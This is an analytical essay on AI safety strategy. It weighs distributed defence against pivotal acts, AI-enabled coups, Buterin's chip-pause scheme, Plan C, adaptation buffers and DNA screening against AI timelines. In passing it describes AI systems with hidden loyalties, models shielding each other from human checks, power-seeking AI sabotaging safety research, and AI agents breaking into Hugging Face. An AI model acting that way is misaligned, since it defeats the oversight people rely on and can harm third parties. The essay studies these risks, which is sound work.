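The case for wide access to AI is stronger when the danger is a sudden seizure of power by a few people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that coup leaders have always needed help from soldiers, officials and others who might refuse, and argues that AI could do those people's work. It identifies three things that would make a coup much easier: AI workers loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties in AI systems that appear to serve everyone, and exclusive access to AI that is very good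 at tasks such as strategy, hacking or weapons design.

Wide access mostly addresses the last of these. If a prime minister's office has the only AI capable of planning a coup, parliament and the courts may not understand what is happening until it is over. If they have AI of similar quality, they can use it to search the government's orders for signs of a plot, protect their communications and work out how to respond. Opposition parties, journalists and other companies could do the same. A lab could widen access without releasing open weights, by giving its best model to several branches of government and to independent auditors but not to the public.

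Broad access to AI protects much less against AI workers loyal to one leader. A general who commands 10,000 autonomous drones can threaten a parliament even if every member has an excellent AI adviser. The relevant protections are a rule that no single person can command the drones and a technical design that makes them refuse illegal orders.

Hidden loyalties can make wide access dangerous, because somebody who planted one in a popular model would gain agents in every office that used it. Open weights let outsiders examine a suspicious model, but they may not recognise a hidden loyalty. Naam's suggestion of using competing models to check each other is useful, provided that the same person hasn't tampered with both.

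### Signs that the balance is tipping

The lag in months between the leader and its rivals is a poor warning sign by itself, because it can stay the same while the gap in capability grows. The number of capability doublings within that lag is more informative. A three-month lag is a quarter of a doubling if capability doubles yearly, but three doublings if it doubles monthly, which would make the leader eight times as capable as its rivals. A rise from a quarter of a doubling to a full one would already be a reason for concern.

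Other evidence would point the same way:

- One lab's research speeds up sharply after it puts a new model to work, and its competitors' research doesn't.
- A lab uses its best model internally for longer and longer before anyone else can buy it, or stops selling it.
- One developer's share of the five leading labs' computing power rises from under 30% to more than half, or owners of data centres start refusing to rent to its rivals.
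- The open-weight lag grows on private tests, even if it looks steady on public ones.
- Armies and police forces come to depend on a single supplier's AI, or give one person sole command of it.
- Auditors find a hidden loyalty in a model, or find that rival companies' models protect each other from human checks.

Gradual disempowerment would have different signs. Workers have received around 60% of America's national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A long fall in either share would suggest that the economy was becoming less dependent on people, especially if governments also began to get most of their revenue from AI companies. Another sign would be laws that ordinary officials could no longer explain without AI.

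Statistical agencies already publish the economic figures, and a decline might be visible for years before it became irreversible. But the pace of research inside a lab is mostly private. With monthly doubling, a company six months ahead could open a ninefold gap in a single quarter, so outsiders who waited for its next public release could learn of the change only after it was decisive.

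## Do distributed plans leave the most dangerous years uncovered?

Critics' main objection to distributed plans is that, even if they describe a safe world, they offer little protection during the acute risk period, before most of the defences exist. If one actor's lead becomes decisive within a few months, there is no time to fit air filters or rewrite the world's software.

### The charge

Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act rests on the claim, quoted in Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning one too weak to be dangerous in itself but strong enough to keep any other AI from destroying the world a year later. As an example of a measure that fails, he describes letting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to make scientifically literate arguments about everything. He thinks this would be "cool", but that Facebook's AI lab would still destroy the world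 six months later. If somebody stopped Facebook, an open-source group might do it after a year.

Distributed plans consist mostly of weak acts in this sense, such as air filters, software fixes and audits. To answer Yudkowsky, supporters of these plans have to show either that many weak acts add up to a strong one or that people can get more time.

There may be little time to build defences. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position that Yudkowsky co-wrote, cites the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If AI research went the same way, AI might be good enough to build defences for only a few months before it was good enough to defeat them. Go is a favourable case for fast progress because a program can practise endlessly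 against itself, whereas nobody can practise rebuilding a power grid that way. But this difference makes the problem worse if AI research turns out to be more like Go than rebuilding a power grid is.

Bensinger and colleagues want governments to mount "a sufficiently aggressive policy response". Yudkowsky had earlier also argued for forceful action, but by a lab.

Seth Herd argued in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that AI would remain dangerous even if every system did what its owner wanted. Once many people own such systems, any one of them could order an AI to improve itself in secret and then attack. If the first to attack usually wins, the owner most ready to attack would probably gain control of the future, and that owner is unlikely to be the kindest.

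Owners who want peace may strike too. Suppose an owner values peace at 100, taking over at 60 and a rival's takeover at 0. That owner should wait only while the chance that any rival strikes is below 40%. With nine rivals, each independently 5% likely to strike, the chance is about 37%. A tenth rival raises it to just over 40%, so waiting no longer makes sense. By this reasoning, the wide access that Naam counts as protection makes peace harder to keep.

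Herd's conclusion depends on the first strike winning. If one hidden AI can't beat all the other owners' AIs combined, an attack is foolish, and wide access helps to deter it. So the argument is strongest when attack has the advantage, which is also when a distributed plan would still be building its defences.

### Does the "AI immune system" hide an enforcer?

Critch accepts much of the criticism that distributed plans leave the most dangerous years uncovered, but he answers with the example of an "AI immune system" of secure computers and electromagnetic pulse emitters, built by many states and companies.

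Yudkowsky replied in the comments that such a network would have to monitor every computer in the world. He asked what violence Critch had in mind for countries that refused, whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. He wrote that "it's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague," and said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how frightening these measures are.

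The emitters sounded worse when other commenters described them more specifically. One thought that a non-nuclear emitter would in practice be a missile with a small explosive warhead. Another said a rogue AI could survive by finding computers out of range, shielding computers, or faking the signal that an emitter had fired.

Yudkowsky is right that the emitters work only if they cover everywhere a rogue AI could run, so the plan must cover what happens when a country refuses. Suppose twenty countries have data centres large enough to matter, and each is 95% likely to install the equipment and keep it working. The chance that all twenty do so is only about 36%. If any of them doesn't, somebody has to decide whether to tolerate the gap or close it by force, and Critch doesn't say who.

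The phrase "world dictatorship" is too strong, though. States police their own airspace and nuclear plants, and they could police their own data centres without a common ruler. In the other half of Critch's example, a company secures its own computers, which doesn't require coercing anyone. An immune system with twenty enforcers would still be a distributed exit, since none of them could impose the outcome alone, but it would be much more coercive than the term "immune system" suggests.

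A larger gap in Critch's reply is timing. The gradual change he counts as an advantage is slow, and it is safer only if there is time to notice mistakes.

### The years before a decisive act

A plan for a decisive act leaves dangerous years uncovered too, because the lab has to prepare for the act while everyone else is still free to build AI. Critch expects the lab to cause fear among its rivals. Suppose preparation takes four years and this fear doubles the yearly risk of catastrophe from 3% to 6%. The total risk before the act then rises from about 11% to about 22%.

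Christiano answers the charge more directly with his free-energy argument. Yudkowsky wants to prevent every other dangerous AI from coming into existence, while Christiano only needs such an AI to find few opportunities when it appears. Weak acts can together reduce those opportunities enough, though they could never guarantee that nobody builds a dangerous AI.

This relies on aligned AI being available in time. In an August 2026 debate, Yudkowsky told Irving that he expected superalignment, which means aligning AI far more capable than people, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions" (*Transcript*, gustaf, 2026). Irving signalled strong disagreement.

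If Yudkowsky is right, Christiano's AI helpers can't be trusted once they become really powerful, and neither can the AI that was supposed to burn the GPUs. Pessimism about alignment is therefore a much better argument for a halt by governments than for a decisive act by a lab. If that pessimism is correct, distributed plans can use only what people and present-day AI can build, and they need more time to build it.

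### Buterin's stopgaps

By January 2025 Buterin had conceded that short timelines were a serious problem for d/acc. His critics thought AGI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years later, and his original essay had offered only vague appeals not to build risky kinds of superintelligence. He therefore asked which regulations he would support if the risk was high and time was short.

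He is wary of regulation partly because rules tend to fit the technology of the day too closely. SB-1047, a failed California bill, would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also thinks that the people most likely to cause an AI catastrophe are in the military, which governments usually exempt from their own safety rules.

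His preferred measure is liability. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does. If they have to pay for the harm it causes, they will want AI that stays under their direction. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold liable the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. More unusually, he would make people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. A hospital or laboratory would then have a financial reason to secure its machines before anyone attacked them.

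That would pay for a lot of defence without a central planner. It would also punish victims of hacking, some of whom could not have stopped a very capable AI however much they spent. It does nothing about armies, as Buterin admits.

If liability were not enough, he would build the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. It could work as follows:

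1. Manufacturers fit every industrial AI chip with a tamper-resistant module. Consumer devices are exempt.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each publish a digital signature. At least one of the three has no military ties.
3. A chip keeps running only if it receives all three signatures.
4. The same signatures work for every chip in the world, so nobody can keep one army's chips running while a rival's go dark.
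5. If the bodies see signs that AI is becoming dangerous, they stop signing, and the chips stop within a week.

Until that moment the scheme would place almost no burden on developers. Inspectors would check at random that the modules were in place. Buterin thinks that a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work, so even a short pause would be valuable.

However, it couldn't start quickly, because the chips already in data centres have no such module. If total computing power doubled every year and every new chip had one, the old chips would still provide more than a tenth of the total for over three years, during which a 90% cut would be impossible. Three years is also how long Buterin's critics expected AGI to take. Governments could shorten the wait by making owners refit or surrender old chips, but that would take far more coercion.

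Better methods would also gradually undo the pause. If they reduced the computing power needed for a given result sixfold each year, the hardware left after a 90% cut could match the original total after about 15 months. After a 99% cut, it would take about 31 months. Progress would probably be slower with so few chips for experiments, but one or two years still seems about the right length to hope for. Buterin himself expects that a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

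### Are the three signatories a securing actor?

While the chips are off, the plan relies on three institutions to hold back the danger. That makes them a securing actor, though a temporary one whose only power is to refuse to sign. They can't favour a country, run a model or give anyone an order.

If the chips need signatures from all three bodies to keep running, a government that wants to keep racing through a pause has to win over all three. But any one body can halt the world's large AI systems alone, and it might do so by mistake or to extract a concession on an unrelated matter. If each body has a 2% chance a year of withholding its signature without good reason, the chance of a needless shutdown is nearly 6% a year. Requiring only two signatures would cut that chance to about 0.1%, but a government would then have to capture only two bodies.

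The rule that nobody gets an exemption creates a problem for a plan based on defence. It stops an army from keeping its own chips running, but it also shuts down the AI that searches hospital software for flaws or designs vaccines. Defenders and anyone trying to evade the pause would both be left with consumer hardware and whatever else wasn't shut down.

The states behind the signatories matter as much, because someone has to make every chip company install the module, and a large manufacturer outside the scheme would defeat it. Buterin wants countries to accept the limit on an equal footing. He rejects AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States gain a decisive lead and then in effect force China to accept limits. Buterin's approach keeps the scheme from becoming American rule, but it requires an agreement between rivals, which has been very hard to get.

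So Buterin partly concedes the charge. His programme is distributed before and after the pause, but during the pause it depends on a small central authority, whose main attraction is that its powers are very limited.

### The argument over Plan C

In the autumn of 2026 Scott Alexander proposed leaving the dangerous years to the companies that care most about safety. His essay *Against SURA* attacked calls to stop unilaterally. By his definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, these calls demand that companies worried about alignment stop even if others race on, that worried employees quit whether they work on safety or capabilities, and that worried countries restrict AI whatever China does.

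Alexander would prefer a global pause. But as Mowshowitz summarises his view, a pause will probably fail, and in many of the futures where humanity survives, it survives through Plan C, in which the careful companies race for a lead. If careful people resign, Plan C loses the staff it depends on. Mowshowitz considers the likely failure of a pause Alexander's strongest point, but expects reasonable forms of stopping to help even Plan C on balance.

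Buterin replied on 28 November by using Alexander's earlier writing against him. Alexander had praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas a punch works equally well for everyone. A race to superintelligence is symmetric in this sense, because a lab that wrongly believes itself to be the good one can advance just as fast.

Buterin also doubts that Plan C would work. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he objects that it assumes someone can align a powerful system and that the leader can keep control of it during a race. If several labs followed the plan, each might see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. He also questions whether rivals would cooperate after one of them had pulled ahead.

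In the last part of his essay, he considers how he would pursue AI safety if he were surer that superintelligence was coming and more opposed to open weights, but kept the same ethics. EconoTimes reports that he suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights between jurisdictions so that no organisation held them all. It also lists cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. He says workers who think frontier AI is too dangerous could quit and explain why in public or, more gently, move to purely beneficial work or leave the field quietly.

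The sandbox resembles the three signatures because a model whose parts sit in three countries runs only while all three cooperate, which gives each a veto. The model might run slowly, because every answer would have to pass through all three sites, and the developer would have to prove that no complete copy existed anywhere else. The arrangement could still let rivals share one powerful system that none of them could use against the others. But it would not restrain a lab that refused to join, which is the case Yudkowsky's charge is about.

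In an answer that Pace partly quotes, Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but argues that they shouldn't surrender if that happens. By analogy, he wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to scrap all its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He also votes for Democrats as the lesser evil and stays on Twitter to avoid leaving it to worse people.

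Pace offers different analogies. In one, the Mexican government learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it, and that a second militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. The government would not be grateful to the second militia. In the other, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would fill the sky with smoke and starve everyone. A country that raced to build such an arsenal to forestall a worse country would itself be threatening the world.

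The analogies differ in whom the weapon endangers. Ukrainian shells fall on an invading army, but a misaligned superintelligence would kill its makers and everyone else. Alexander's comparisons therefore fit if the careful lab would probably align its superintelligence, and Pace's fit if it probably wouldn't.

Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Say the careful lab's superintelligence would turn out well 60% of the time, and a careless lab's 20%. If the careful lab stops, let x be the chance that the world uses the extra time to stop the careless lab as well or to make its AI harmless. Stopping is the better choice if

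x + 0.2(1 − x) > 0.6,

so x has to be above one half. If the careful lab's own chance of success is only 25%, x has to be above just 6%. Good intentions matter less here than how much safer the careful lab really is, and a lab in a race is badly placed to judge that about itself.

Plan C also leaves a gap after the careful company releases its aligned AI, because its less careful rivals will still exist. If the aligned AI disables their projects, Plan C is a pivotal act after all. If it leaves them alone, people will need the defences they would have been building under a distributed plan.

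### Distributed defence as part of another plan

Buterin calls liability and the hardware pause "temporary stopgaps", and says people need something more stable to follow them. Convergence Analysis likewise thought defensive acceleration might work better as a complement to another theory of victory. On this view, a pause or a treaty covers the first years, and defence makes it safe to relax it afterwards.

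A simple model shows why building defences and pausing belong together. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 6% a year. Building defences takes ten years and lowers the yearly risk in equal steps until it reaches zero. A two-year pause cuts the risk to 1% a year while it lasts.

| What people do | Chance of catastrophe over twelve years |
|---|---|
| Neither pause nor build defences | 52% |
| Pause, but build no defences | 47% |
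| Build defences without a pause | 29% |
| Pause first, and start on defences only afterwards | 30% |
| Pause, and build at the usual pace throughout | 21% |
| Pause, and do five years of building during it | 11% |

A pause by itself achieves little, because the danger returns when it ends. It achieves far more if people use the time to build defences. Since a pause that stops this work is worth nothing, there is a strong reason to let defenders keep some computing power during any pause, even though every exemption makes cheating easier to hide.

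Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a larger plan that already includes this kind of defence, even though it centres on one state. RAND, an American research institute, recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy for the United States because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go. One of its four parts is to strengthen the ability of citizens, companies and governments to respond, for example by raising AI literacy and preparing for crises. The others include tools to verify possible agreements and an overhaul of the national security agencies. Buterin would dislike some of the strategy, because its goal is American advantage as well as human survival.

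Distributed defence would make each of the other plans less brittle. Inspectors who need six months to find a hidden project are good enough if the world can withstand what the project produces in that time. A company with a lead has less reason to attack its rivals if their mistakes would do limited damage. Verified software in a hospital also protects the hospital against the leading company's own AI, which matters if that company is less trustworthy than it thought. If a treaty collapses after ten years, the filters and the repaired software would remain in place.

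## What would have to be in place for a distributed exit to work?

Distributed defences would make almost any plan safer, but a plan that relies on them alone needs five conditions to hold at once. Defenders have to install protection before attackers gain the same capability. Several developers have to stay near the frontier, and most of the capable AI systems in use have to do what their users want and the law allows. People have to notice breaches quickly. There must also be no attack that takes few resources and has no defence.

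Outsiders can check most of these, at least roughly:

| Condition | What to measure | Latest figures | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence comes first | Months until most exposed systems have protection, compared with months until attackers have the capability | Open-weight models matched Mythos at hacking in about seven months; by November, maintainers had fixed 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported | Labs that delay wide release, regulators, and anyone who pays for repairs |
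| Several developers near the frontier | Number of developers less than one capability doubling behind the leader | Three American companies within a few months of one another; best open-weight model 93 days behind | Competition authorities, owners of data centres, governments that control chip exports |
| Capable systems are aligned | Share of AI computing power running systems that pass independent tests of obedience to users and the law | No agreed figure; OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | Labs, outside testers, and customers who refuse untested systems |
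| People notice breaches | Days from a breach to its discovery, and then until the victim hears of it | About a week for OpenAI to notice the Hugging Face break-in; more than two months before Australia heard about Medicare | Labs, auditors, and legislators who set reporting deadlines |
| No cheap attack without a defence | Number of attacks that a small group could afford and nobody could block | Unknown; about a fifth of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened | Scientists, journals, suppliers and research funders |

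Of the five conditions, only the number of developers looks satisfactory today, and that could change within months if one lab's research speeds up. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding and the chances were independent, all five would hold only about a third of the time. They probably aren't independent, since aligned AI would also help to build defences and spot breaches, but even then the chance of all five holding can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one.

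The last condition is the hardest to check because nobody can count undiscovered attacks. Known gaps are already a concern. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American biosecurity system structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat.

### When AI is useful but not yet too dangerous

AI can help build the defences only if it becomes good enough for the work before it becomes too dangerous to use. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the period between these two points the "sweet spot", when AI systems could radically improve people's ability to deal with AI but, given the precautions in place, couldn't disempower humanity.

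Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, people use safe AI to get better at building stronger systems safely, judging how dangerous a system is, and holding back when they need to. This lets them use stronger AI safely, which helps them improve further. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. If alignment research still depends on human labour when capability research doesn't, he expects disaster unless alignment turns out to be fairly easy or people hold back a great deal.

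Some of the work Carlsmith has in mind is also part of d/acc, such as proving that software is secure and speeding up vaccines. His aim is narrower than Buterin's, because he is concerned only with the alignment problem. Like Christiano, he thinks a very large number of small improvements could replace a single pivotal act.

Better defences lengthen the sweet spot by raising the capability an AI would need to take over. Suppose the sweet spot covers three doublings of capability. It lasts three years if capability doubles yearly, but three months if capability doubles monthly. Defences that added a fourth doubling would extend it by a year in the first case and only a month in the second.

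If people can hold back for only a limited time, the sweet spot is therefore a good time to do it. Carlsmith isn't sure that restraint is limited in this way, since an early pause could make later ones easier. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards dangerous AI while promising to stop at the last moment, which is a fair criticism of Plan C.

The sweet spot may not exist, because any AI able to help this much might also be able to take over. People might be unable to tell good safety research from bad, or a power-seeking AI might sabotage that research while doing other work well. AI might also become able to speed up AI research before it has the skills for safety work. Carlsmith's follow-up, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, treats shortages of time, money, computing power and staff as extremely serious, and its only answer is to make the time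 and do the work.

Carlsmith's basic diagram shows only one developer, but a distributed plan involves several. A commenter pointed out that each developer has its own limit on what it can safely build, and that humanity's survival depends on every developer staying within its limit. If five labs each have an independent 90% chance of doing so, all five succeed only 59% of the time. Research by the careful labs reduces the risk from a careless one only if that lab adopts it or the rest of the world can withstand that lab's mistakes.

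### Adaptation buffers

For deliberate misuse, the time available depends on how long a capability takes to reach attackers. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls this time an "adaptation buffer". At first only a developer with a world-class computing cluster can produce a new capability. The cost of reproducing it then falls so quickly that a couple of years later it may run on a gaming chip.

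Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks governments can realistically monitor the few largest projects at any given time, but that keeping a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox, from everyone indefinitely would mean watching more people every year. She compares this to nuclear bombs needing less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect because soil contains traces of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* adds that nuclear controls were enormously costly even though enriched uranium gave inspectors a physical bottleneck.

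She would lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release for a while and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. In simple terms,

buffer = warning before the capability appears + time it takes to spread.

Defences will be ready in time only if the buffer is longer than the time needed to design and install them. Mythos-level hacking capability took about seven months to spread. A clear warning five months before Mythos would have given defenders about a year.

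Toner doesn't claim this will always be enough. If several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic and political turmoil, she wouldn't like humanity's chances. She is also much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI takeover, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. The formula gives another reason for doubt, since a misaligned model inside the lab that built it doesn't have to spread to be dangerous, so any buffer has to come entirely from early warning.

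### What society could do with the time

Defenders could use the buffer in several ways. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, consider what people can do once a dangerous capability exists and has spread. One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal secret documents:

- **Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or more costly. The company could hide its employees' contact details, and the state could punish offenders.
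- **Defence** keeps the attempt from succeeding. The company could train its staff and let very few people open the most sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after a success. The company could keep false documents among the real ones, so that the thief doesn't know which to believe.

If avoidance, defence and remedy each stop 90% of the harm that reaches them, a thousandth of the harm gets through. An irreversible catastrophe can't be remedied, so a hundredth gets through. To bring that back down to a thousandth, avoidance and defence would each have to stop about 97%.

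Bernardi and colleagues want society to be resilient, which they define as having the capacity to keep repeating a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. This is demanding because a cycle that takes three years can't keep up with models that change every few months. Measures to reduce smoking took decades even after people widely understood the harm.

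### DNA screening shows how long the cycle takes

Screening of DNA orders is further along than most biological defences, partly because so few companies have to act. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after its own deadline. The policy requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and run every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, through a screening program that NIST has tested. The same buyers must also use certified suppliers for benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, and these machines must not run any job that such a program hasn't authorised.

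The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A Chinese account of the policy, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), reports two further gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about orders too short for the screening rule to cover, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the many machines already in use, which owners don't have to trade in. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) gives an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened.

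The threat also changed while officials were writing the rule. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say that over about six months, new ways to assemble genomes from short pieces meant that screening gene-length orders was no longer enough by itself. They add that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless those methods are improved further. Their non-profit, Sentinel Bio, is working on screening shorter sequences and on better algorithms, but accepts that screening might one day matter less than it had hoped.

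Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which come from IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, are that more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and nine in ten of those recognised a particular dangerous order, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would still have a 28% chance of getting the order through, and one who knew which suppliers didn't screen would almost always succeed. The roadmap therefore also asks governments and companies to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers are weak.

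Other countries might adopt screening without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules on market access could spread it, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep American customers. This would work much like the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, but it would give suppliers without American customers no reason to comply.

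### The defences compared with an AI forecast

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast leaves very little time to put any of this in place. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

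Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, of how fast Anthropic is making progress. They calculate from it that AI is already speeding up that progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%.

The table compares this forecast with dates for three defences:

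| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| AI can replace the best human AI researchers (forecast) | 2027 |
| American DNA rule takes full effect for federally funded buyers | October 2027 |
| A capability that appears at the end of 2027 reaches open-weight models, if the lag is again seven months | Mid-2028 |
| Google finishes replacing its old encryption (its own target) | 2029 |
| More than 80% of DNA suppliers screen orders and customers (campaigners' goal) | 2030 |
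| American federal agencies replace encryption on their most important systems | 2030 to 2031 |
| 80% of buildings have much cleaner air, if owners act only when they replace ventilation | About 2043 |

Greg Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports Google's date and a requirement that new purchases for American national security systems use quantum-resistant methods from January 2027. Older equipment will take longer to switch, and some of it can't receive software updates at all.

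The date for clean air is only an illustration, because the building standard is voluntary and has no timetable. The date is based on the assumption that ventilation systems last 20 years, so 5% of buildings improve each year. Portable filters could reach schools and hospitals much sooner if somebody bought them.

On these dates, the federal DNA rule arrives in time, though with the gaps already described. The encryption targets are about one to three years too late for mid-2028, and clean air is about fifteen years too late. Superhuman AI researchers could help with some of the remaining work, such as rewriting old software, but they couldn't install filters in a million buildings. A distributed plan based on this forecast has to slow AI down or prioritize what people can install within about eighteen months. A stock of good masks might then be more useful than a better ventilation system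 that few buildings would have in time.

The forecast could be wrong by years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the expected date for full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier models did. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. If the superhuman researcher arrived in 2030 instead, much of the new encryption might be ready, but most buildings still wouldn't be.

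### Who pays for defence?

More money would shorten some of these delays, but each payer gets only part of the benefit. Suppose an open vaccine design costs $50 million and is worth $1 to each of a billion people. The world gains twenty times what it spends, but a country of 40 million people gains only $40 million, so it won't pay for the design alone. A larger country would rather wait for someone else to pay.

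Buterin has worked on several ways to fund such projects without a central planner. In quadratic funding, many small donations attract more matching money than one large donation. If n people give amounts c₁ to cₙ, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

A hundred people who give $1 each therefore raise $10,000, with $9,900 of it coming from a matching fund. One person who gives $100 attracts no matching money. The formula favors projects with wide support, but one person can exploit it by posing as a hundred donors. Buterin accepts the criticism that it becomes a popularity contest, in which obscure software that everyone depends on gets nothing.

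Retroactive funding pays for work after it has proved useful. The Optimism blockchain project has a small group of experts choose the winners, which makes popularity matter less but personal connections matter more. Retroactive funding is poorly suited to defence against catastrophe, because nobody sees the outbreak that a filter prevented, and the builders need money before they finish. In deep funding, Buterin's scheme with jurors and competing AI models, people make only narrow comparisons because they judge large quantities badly. He cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000 of them or 200,000.

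All three schemes divide money that someone else has to provide, and the amounts are small compared with spending on AI. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security, and Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines. At $300,000 each, 50 specialists would cost $15 million a year, or about 0.03% of what OpenAI alone has committed to computing in 2026.

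Governments and companies fund some defence, but often on uncertain terms. The White House told NIST to test the DNA screening programs, but NTI points out that this work is only "subject to the availability of funding". Glasswing's $100 million of free model use helped find flaws but didn't by itself pay volunteers to fix them. For comparison, Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

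AI companies could also contribute computing power by reserving a fixed share of it for defensive work. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, but it dissolved the team responsible less than a year later. Such a pledge would be more useful if an outside auditor could check it every month.

### Conditions that conflict

Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. Delaying a model's public release gives users chosen for early access time to repair their systems, but leaves other defenders with weaker tools. Concealing which DNA suppliers are careless keeps attackers uncertain, but also keeps the public from finding out. Inspectors could see the full record in confidence, but that would give a small group more power.

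Making misalignment less likely can conflict with keeping AI systems diverse. Suppose four developers use separate training methods, each with an independent 10% chance of producing a misaligned system. At least one system will be misaligned in 34% of cases, but all four almost never will be. If the developers all adopt one better method with a 2% chance of failure, the chance of any misalignment falls to 2%, but all four systems would then be misaligned together. Sharing the better method is the right choice if a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, while separate methods are safer if the other three systems could contain it.

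The most serious conflict is between having near-equal rivals and having time for safety work. In Gan's model, a lab needed at least 17 months of safety research before it could proceed without exceeding the permitted risk. The leading companies are a few months apart, so none could stop for that long and stay in front.

An agreement to slow down together could provide the time without giving one company control. Axios' *First look* describes a July 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown, and several companies in several countries would develop AI gradually, sharing nearly everything except their model weights. But neither government would have much reason to trust the agreement while a lab can take a week to notice what its own agents have done. People would therefore have to build better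 detection before the slowdown, while AI is still advancing at its current pace.
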